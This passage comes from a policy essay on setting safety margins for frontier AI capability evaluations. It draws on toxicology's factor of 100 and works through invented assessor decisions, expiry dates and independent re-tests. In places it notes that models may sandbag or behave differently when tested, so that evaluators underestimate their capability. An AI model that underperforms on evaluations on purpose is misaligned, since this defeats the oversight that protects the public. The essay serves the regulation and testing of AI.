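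The same policy included a margin in its definition of the threshold. Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous capability, or could acquire it through post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the model's total training cost. For a model that cost $200 million to train, evaluators would have to consider what up to $2 million of fine-tuning, tools and prompting could add. They could test this directly by spending the money. But the margin grows with the cost of the model, even though an attacker's budget does not. The margin also covered only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time.

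The current version of the policy, 3.4, relies much more on judgment. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low instead of fixed safety levels, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It keeps the idea of an early warning for automated AI research, suggesting that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. A good argument can account for facts that a sixfold buffer leaves out, but an outsider cannot easily tell how large the elicitation gap could be before the argument failed.

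A limit on a model's perplexity would avoid elicitation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on this measure. On OpenAI's main internal dataset, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, so a limit of 0.72 would leave a margin of at least 0.02. But Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so the limit would not account for capabilities gained from larger token budgets. Developers would also have to agree on a dataset.

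The margin could also be measured in time. A rule could require that a model stay below the threshold even if its capability rose for six months at the recent rate of progress. Six months of progress would multiply cyber time horizons by 1.7 if they doubled every 8 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025, and by 2.4 if they doubled every 4.7 months, as it estimated three months later. The margin would adjust to progress if someone kept the rate up to date. However, these rates describe new models, and the elicitation of an existing model may improve at a different pace.

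A lower alarm threshold does less harm when it is wrongly triggered, because a model that crosses it can be investigated more closely instead of failing. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a capability threshold. If the model's automated test scores stay below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The protection then depends entirely on how far the alarm is below the real threshold. If poor elicitation keeps the score below the alarm, nobody has to start the investigation that might reveal the mistake.

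OpenAI's framework allows a "conservative upper bound" for a model that sandbags, and a rule could also set that bound by convention. If such a model scores 20% on a biology test and the best comparable model scores 65%, the assessor could assume 65% until the developer overcame the sandbagging. That figure would still be too low for a model better than all its predecessors, so a stricter rule would assume that the model is above the threshold.

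The largest gap seen in past models may look like the most objective choice, and there is a simple argument for it. Suppose that a new model's gap is no more likely to be the largest than any of the gaps in n earlier models. Then

probability that the new gap is larger than all the earlier ones = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

If the next gap is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 19 earlier ones, the probability that it exceeds them all is 5%, whatever the distribution of gaps. That assumption is hard to defend. It fails if gaps grow from one model generation to the next, and the record contains only gaps that somebody managed to close.

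Which past gap is the largest depends on the scale. The Naptime gap is larger than the gap between Astra's two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 both in percentage points (66 compared with 37) and as a multiple (about 14 compared with 1.6). But the Astra gap is larger in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Astra's second harness multiplied the odds by nearly 600, while Naptime's scaffold multiplied them by about 47. A rule that uses the largest known gap must therefore specify a scale, preferably before anyone knows which models the rule will affect.

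### Toxicology's factor of 100

Toxicologists have set margins by convention for about seventy years. They give a chemical to animals, find the highest dose at which they observe no harm, and divide it by 100 to get a limit for people:

acceptable daily intake = highest dose without observed harm ÷ (10 × 10)

If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

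Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor of 100 for food additives in 1954. They argued that people may be more sensitive than laboratory animals, that people differ from one another, and that experiments use few animals compared with the number of people who will eat the food. These are good reasons for a margin, but they do not show that it should be 100. Toxicologists later interpreted the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by another 10 for differences among people.

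Data can replace parts of this default. Under a scheme that the World Health Organization adopted, toxicologists split the factor of 10 for differences between animals and people into 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly the tissues react. If a study shows that people and rats remove the chemical at the same rate, the 4 becomes 1, the total factor falls to 25 (1 × 2.5 × 10), and the limit rises from 0.5 to 2 milligrams. If people remove it eight times more slowly, the total rises to 200 (8 × 2.5 × 10) and the limit falls to 0.25 milligrams. The default applies unless there is a study, so a manufacturer that expects a favourable result has a reason to pay for one.

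American pesticide law adds another factor of this kind. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires an extra tenfold margin for infants and children, and lets the Environmental Protection Agency use a different margin only if reliable data show that it would be safe for them. The law thus sets both the size of the default margin and the standard of evidence for departing from it.

Some critics consider the factor of 100 too strict, because multiplying cautious assumptions can produce a combination that almost never occurs. The full factor is needed only when a person is ten times as sensitive as the average human to a chemical that affects humans ten times as strongly as rats. Others, including the toxicologist Andreas Kortenkamp, argue that the factor doesn't cover the worst case, because for some chemicals one of these differences alone exceeds ten, and the factor leaves no extra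 margin for people exposed to many chemicals at once. Both criticisms can be right, because one number for all chemicals will be too high for some and too low for others. Using a single default is tolerable mainly because better data on a chemical can replace it.

Comparing AI with toxicology supports having a default that data can replace, but not any particular number. Toxicologists have animal and human data for many chemicals, so they can check how often a factor of 10 is enough. The World Health Organization has also published a method that replaces the fixed factors with probability distributions. AI evaluators have only a small, mixed collection of known gaps. Human biology changes little from year to year, while elicitation methods keep improving, and an AI model, unlike a chemical, may behave differently because it is being tested.

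The units differ too. Halving a dose halves the number of molecules, but halving a model's horizon from 40 hours to 20 does not obviously make it half as dangerous. And even when a chemical needs a large margin, people can often still use it in smaller amounts. A developer cannot release a hundredth of a model's capability, although restricting who may use the model, or for what, comes fairly close.

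### One model with two scores

A rule that sets a margin but doesn't specify how to elicit the model's capability can produce odd results. Suppose the AI Security Institute's two estimates for the best models, 2 hours with a small token budget and 14 hours with a large one, both describe a single model, and the threshold is again 40 hours.

| Token budget | Score | Margin factor | Score × factor | Verdict |
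|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 10 | 20 hours | pass |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 3 | 42 hours | fail |

The threefold margin is stricter here than the tenfold one, and the model fails it but passes the tenfold margin. This is because the tenfold margin applies to the result from the small token budget, while the threefold margin applies to the result from the larger one. The larger budget alone accounts for a factor of 7, so the tenfold margin leaves a factor of only about 1.4 (10 ÷ 7) for better scaffolds, further training and everything else, whereas the threefold margin leaves the full 3. A rule based on the small budget would need a factor of 21 (3 × 7) to be as strict as the threefold rule.

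A margin therefore has no definite meaning until the rule specifies how to elicit the capability being scored. Many developers' policies could not supply that specification. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts deployment safeguards in 12 policies but capability elicitation in only 7. A regulator that added the same numerical margin to all 12 could be requiring very different levels of protection.

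The second row fails only narrowly. With a threefold margin, any estimate below 13.3 hours passes, and the 14-hour estimate is uncertain. An assessor should account for sampling error before applying the margin, because otherwise that error would use up part of a margin the rule-writer intended for under-elicitation. For instance, if a 95% confidence interval for the score ran up to 20 hours, a cautious assessor would multiply 20 by 3 and get 60.

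### How a fixed margin fails

A factor that is large enough today may be too small for the next generation of models. In the AI Security Institute's recent data, time horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that continued, the large-budget horizon would triple from 14 to about 42 hours while the small-budget horizon doubled from 2 to 4, and the gap between them would grow from 7 times to more than 10. A model that scored 3.9 hours on the small budget would still pass with a tenfold margin, because 10 × 3.9 is 39, but it would probably exceed the threshold if run with 50 million tokens.

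A large margin also fails models that score well below the threshold. With a factor of 10, a model that scores 5 hours fails just like one that scores 39. If the leading models' horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would take about 16 months to grow from 4 hours to the 40-hour threshold, and every leading model would fail during that time, even if none had hidden capability. With a factor of 3, the period would be about 7 months. Developers would have good reason to press for a smaller margin or a higher threshold, and a regulator might give in just as the models were becoming dangerous.

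The pressure depends on what happens to a model that fails. In the earlier example, the loss from failing a harmless model is 10 if the developer must add heavy safeguards and 30 if the developer must hold it back. A regulator can therefore defend a generous margin more easily when failing leads to safeguards than when it leads to a ban.

The worst failure of a fixed margin is that it rewards weak testing, so the public gets the least protection from developers that test least. With a factor of 10, each hour of capability that evaluators find adds 10 hours to the adjusted score, which the assessor compares with the threshold. A developer that stops testing at 2.5 million tokens has an adjusted score of 20 hours and passes. If it goes on to test with 50 million, its adjusted score rises to 140 hours and it fails.

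### Making the margin depend on the evidence

The repair is to start with a large margin and reduce it as the developer produces better evidence of elicitation. The reductions cannot be arbitrary, however. If the factor for a weak test is too small, developers will still prefer the weak test. To prevent this, the rule-writer can work backwards from the most thorough test:

factor without a step = factor with the step × largest gain that the step has produced in comparable models

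In the example, a larger token budget produced a sevenfold gain. Suppose also that training on the task itself raised comparable models' scores by a factor of at most 1.5, and that the regulator wants a factor of 2 to remain after all the required tests. The 1.5 and the 2 are invented for illustration.

| Elicitation behind the score | Margin factor | Passing scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 21 | below 1.9 hours |
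| 50 million tokens | 3 | below 13.3 hours |
| 50 million tokens and training on the task | 2 | below 20 hours |

The model that scored 2 hours now fails on the small budget, since 21 × 2 is 42. Its developer can retest it with 50 million tokens. If the score rises to only 4 hours, the adjusted score falls from 42 to 12 and the model passes. If it rises to 14 hours, the adjusted score is still 42, and the developer can then train the model on the task. If it scored 16 hours after training, the adjusted score would be 32 and the model would pass. A score of 21 hours would give 42 again and confirm the failure.

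A further test therefore lowers the adjusted score whenever it produces a smaller gain than the largest on record. This gives the developer of a harmless model a reason to keep testing, as a chemical manufacturer has when it expects good results. A developer that tests badly gets no advantage from the low score. The regulator can also use the previous section's method, which substitutes an assumed gain for a missing result, because it is the same calculation done one step at a time.

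Some of the incentive problem remains. A model that scores 1.8 hours on the small budget passes with an adjusted score of 37.8, so its developer has no reason to test it on the larger budget. If the larger budget would have raised its score eightfold, to 14.4 hours, its adjusted score would have been 43.2. To catch such cases, the rule could set a minimum level of elicitation below which no model passes, or let an outside evaluator run the larger test on models that pass easily.

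Once someone finds an eightfold gain, the regulator should raise the factor for the small budget from 21 to 24. Like a fixed margin, a margin that can only shrink could not respond to evidence that gaps are growing. Chemical data can raise a safety factor as well as lower it, and a rule for AI should allow both. To limit lobbying, the regulator could commit in advance to a formula and a group of comparable models, such as those released in the past year, and then update the numbers as results come in.

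The developer should get a smaller margin only for evidence that would have revealed a gap if one existed. For instance, if performance plateaus as the token budget grows, only the allowance for tokens should shrink. If evaluators recovered planted abilities without knowing where they were, that might justify lowering the final factor of 2 a little. But the factor should stay above 1, because evaluators can't test the model with scaffolds that haven't been invented yet.

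No safety factor can account for a model that sandbags either, because the model can lower the score that the assessor multiplies. In that case, the assessor needs to presume danger instead of applying a margin.

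## A worked decision, and when to reopen it

In this invented example, two developers each submit a file on a new model to the same assessor. In both files, the model failed all 299 attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The example shows how a presumption, a standard of effort and a margin can produce different verdicts on identical scores.

The capability threshold is a 10% success rate on this exercise. The relevant attacker is a small criminal group that can reach the models only through the developers' servers. Both developers sell a fine-tuning service, so the group could also train the models.

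| | File A (invented) | File B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0 of 299 | 0 of 299 |
| Token budget | 2.5 million only | up to 50 million, with a flat curve over the last tenfold rise |
| Training on the task itself | none | yes, before the 299 attempts |
| Planted abilities recovered | no test | 18 of 20 |

File B's evaluators counted how many of the attack's 20 steps the model completed, and the average was 9 with 5 million tokens and still 9 with 50 million. They counted steps because a model that never completes the attack has a success rate of zero at every budget, so a curve of successes would be flat whatever the reason for the failures.

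### The presumption, the effort and the margin

Both models did much better than their predecessors on general hacking tasks, which the regulator's rule treats as a warning sign. The assessor therefore presumes that both are above the threshold. The probability of this, p, initially ranges from 0.02 to 0.4. Under the earlier loss table, a developer that wants light safeguards has to bring the top of the range below 1/9.

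File A fails the standard of effort because the criminal group could afford more than 2.5 million tokens and could train the model, and the developer tried neither. It was reasonable to ask for both. The UK AI Security Institute's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so 299 of them would cost roughly $3,000, plus the engineers' time. The assessor therefore leaves File A's range unchanged.

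File B's developer did the obvious further tests, but the assessor should still look at the failures. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a broken tool had spoiled 10% of the attempts, five samples would miss it 59% of the time, and 29 samples would miss it less than 5% of the time. The EU's AI Office can ask for more than five samples, and it should in a case like this. Suppose the samples show no such fault.

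A run of 299 independent failures puts the success rate below 1% with 95% confidence, for the elicitation the evaluators used. To add the margin, multiply that bound by the previous section's invented factors, which were 21 for a score from the small budget and 2 for a score from the large budget with task-specific training. Those factors were meant for time horizons, so applying them to success rates is another convention. File A's adjusted bound is 21%, which is over the threshold, and File B's is 2%.

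The effort standard has to come before the margin, or File A's developer could pass by repeating its weak test. About 3,000 failures in a row would lower the bound to 0.1%, and 21 times 0.1% is only 2.1%.

### From the files to the safeguards

The assessor now gives File B a range of 0 to 0.08. This is a judgement, and no formula produces it from the file. The planted-capability test supports part of it. Recovering 18 of 20 abilities means that the search might miss up to 28% of abilities like the planted ones, at the 95% bound. If p starts at 0.4 and harmless models always pass, then

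p after the planted test = (0.4 × 0.28) ÷ (0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6) ≈ 0.16

The remaining drop, from 16% to 8%, has to come from the other evidence. For that, the assessor must think that a flat curve and a failure after task-specific training are a little over twice as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. That seems reasonable if the planted abilities are a fair sample of natural ones.

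A sceptic who thought only half of natural gaps resemble the planted ones would put the miss rate at 64% and p at 30% after the planted test. To bring p down to 8%, the remaining evidence would have to be almost five times as probable for a harmless model as for one that is not. The sceptic could fairly refuse to go that low, which is another reason to fix the ranges before any file arrives.

| | File A | File B |
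|---|---|---|
| Range for p | 0.02 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.08 |
| Worst expected loss, light safeguards | 40 | 8 |
| Worst expected loss, heavy safeguards | 14 | 10.8 |
| Verdict | heavy safeguards | light safeguards |

File A's developer can still run the missing tests and apply again. If the model is harmless, that is probably cheaper than keeping the heavy safeguards.

Under the opposite presumption, the regulator would have to show that each model is above the threshold. Neither file contains a success, so both models would get light safeguards. Comparing the options by their best case gives the same result. File B's developer would have paid for the extra tests and gained nothing, while risking that one would succeed.

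### Publishing the weights

Suppose both developers now want to publish their models' weights. Users could remove any safeguards, so the heavy-safeguard option is no longer available. Neither developer could recall the weights, and attackers could keep improving their methods for years. To reflect this, let the loss from releasing a model above the threshold rise from 100 to 1,000.

| Option | Loss if below | Loss if above | Worst expected loss, File A | Worst expected loss, File B |
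|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 80 |
| Hold back | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Holding back is now better even for File B. Publishing has the lower expected loss only if 1,000p is less than 30, so the top of the range would have to be under 3%.

Very few files could support that figure. If the planted test alone had to lower p from 40% to 3%, the evaluators would need to recover 64 out of 64 planted abilities. Even then, they would have tested the model only with today's methods, while people who download the weights will also be able to use methods developed over the next year.

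Supporters of open models could object that the table ignores the benefits of publication, such as independent research and freedom from a single supplier. If these benefits are worth 20 units when the model is harmless, the break-even probability rises to about 4.9%, but File B's probability is still higher. Publishing File B's model would be the better choice only if the benefits exceeded 54 units.

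A stronger objection is that an equally capable model may already be available for download, in which case publishing another adds less danger. If the added loss were 300, the break-even probability would be 10% and File B would pass. The European Commission's chapter similarly exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one anyone can download. But the comparison is only as reliable as the elicitation, because a barely tested model can look less capable than an open one that thousands of people have spent a year improving.

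The developer could also delay the irreversible step of publishing the weights. The chapter's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users at first, expanding it as monitoring results come in, and not publishing the weights initially. Hosting the model for six months would give File B's developer more evidence while still allowing the developer to withdraw the model.

### Why a pass must expire

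The light safeguards for File B are based on what attackers could do with the methods available when the evaluators tested the model. A pass with no end date would also be a claim about methods nobody has seen.

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and his co-authors, proposes limiting approval to a "deployment window", a fixed period during which the model may operate in a stated setting. The developer would need a reassessment to extend the window, much as operators in other industries must renew their safety certificates. Auditors would also monitor the model during the window and revoke the approval if the argument for safety no longer held.

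Redwood Research explains why fixed periods make the problem easier. Evaluators cannot bound what a model might do in a deployment that keeps changing, but they can treat that deployment as a series of short, unchanging ones. For each one, they test under conditions at least as dangerous as the current ones, then repeat the tests when scaffolds or training methods advance. Lone attackers and the red team can both read newly published methods, so the red team should keep its advantage. This works only while the developer can withdraw the model.

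How long a pass lasts should depend on how close the case was. Suppose the assessor judges that each month of outside progress adds one percentage point to the top of File B's range. That figure would rise from 8% to 11% in three months and exceed the break-even point in the fourth, so the pass should last three months. A six-month pass would require a starting figure of about 5%.

Short intervals between evaluations can make the tests worse. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that the extra days gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

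A regulator could combine the two intervals by requiring a quick automated check every three months and a full re-test every six. The quick check could repeat a sample of the attempts with the best new scaffold. If the model completed 12 steps instead of 9, the full re-test would start early.

### What should reopen a file early

An expiry date catches slow changes that nobody reports. For sudden ones, the developer should record in advance which facts the pass depends on, and the assessor should attach an event to each. For File B, the list might look like this:

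| What the pass depends on | Event that reopens the file |
|---|---|
| Untried methods would no more than double the success rate | A new method more than doubles a comparable model's success rate on similar exercises |
| The attacker cannot afford much more than 50 million tokens per attempt | The price of running the model falls by half |
| The model cannot complete the attack | A user, monitor or outside tester sees it do so, or sees it complete a step it always failed in the tests |
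| Only the developer has the weights | Someone steals or leaks them |

The first event needs a minimum size, because researchers publish small improvements all the time. When computing gets cheaper, the same money buys longer attempts, at budgets where nobody has measured the curve, and more of them. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 26% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance. A large fall in price may therefore mean that the threshold itself should be lower.

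Behaviour in use gives the most direct evidence, but it may come late because a criminal who finds a better method has no reason to report it. Outside researchers do have a reason to report what they find. The European Commission's chapter requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply if the model counts as similarly safe to an approved one. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

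Reopening a decision should restore the presumption, so that the model gets heavy safeguards while evaluators repeat the tests. It should not mean that the model has failed. If the weights are stolen, however, no safeguard on the developer's servers can stop the thief. Defenders could still learn from a re-test what to prepare for.

Existing rules contain many of these triggers. Under Measure 7.6 of the Commission's chapter, a developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. Examples include a listed condition coming true, the model being used with new tools or more computing power, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

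Reopening one file may also reopen others. If a developer skipped requirements for a new model because it was similarly safe to an approved one, and the approved model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or meet the requirements it skipped.

The chapter also requires a new report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, but exempts models whose capabilities have not changed. File B's developer might claim this exception because the weights are the same, even if attackers can now get much more out of them. The duty to respond to better evaluation methods should prevent this if the developer notices the new methods and considers them material. A rule-writer could close the gap by defining capability as latent capability.

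OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the chapter closely but is looser in places. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is needed, and lists further training, riskier uses and serious incidents as examples of reasons for one. It does not list better elicitation, although elsewhere it says it treats a single test as a lower bound because elicitation progresses. The list is not complete, so OpenAI could still act on a new elicitation method, but nothing in the text clearly obliges it to.

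In its current policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, so older models get regular reviews. The triggers for an earlier analysis apply to new models that are significantly more capable or more dangerous than those already analysed. If a scaffold doubled an old model's success rate the day after a report, Anthropic might not analyse the change until the next one.

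### Who pays for the re-test, and who runs it

The developer should pay for the testing, because it profits from the model and bears the burden of proof. But it should not choose the evaluators, since those who depend on it for their next contract have a reason to search less thoroughly. The regulator could instead collect a fee with each application, put it in a common fund and assign the evaluators. The fund could cover part of the cost for small companies.

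Anthropic's rules for external reviewers are a useful model of independence. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But these reviewers only comment on a written report, usually within 30 days, and the roughly annual outside review of Anthropic's compliance covers procedure, not substance. Neither review replaces testing by people who run the model and try to make it succeed.

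*Safety Cases* offers outside experts a better role. It recommends that they write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's argument that it is safe. Regulators could fund red teams to do this. For File B, such a team would start from the list of methods already tried and spend its time on methods not on it.

The developer's staff would still need to help, because they know the model and can fix broken tools quickly. They could propose methods and check the set-up, but the outside team would decide what to run and send the results to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

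Some of the fund could go to bounties for anyone who pushes a model that has passed over its threshold and reports the method privately. This would keep people testing older models that are still in use. Quick payment matters more than the size of the bounty, and so does legal protection, since the finder may have had to break the model's terms of use.

If the pass expires before the re-test is finished, the model should return to heavy safeguards automatically. This gives the developer a reason to apply for renewal early and cooperate, and the regulator does not have to prove anything to end the pass.
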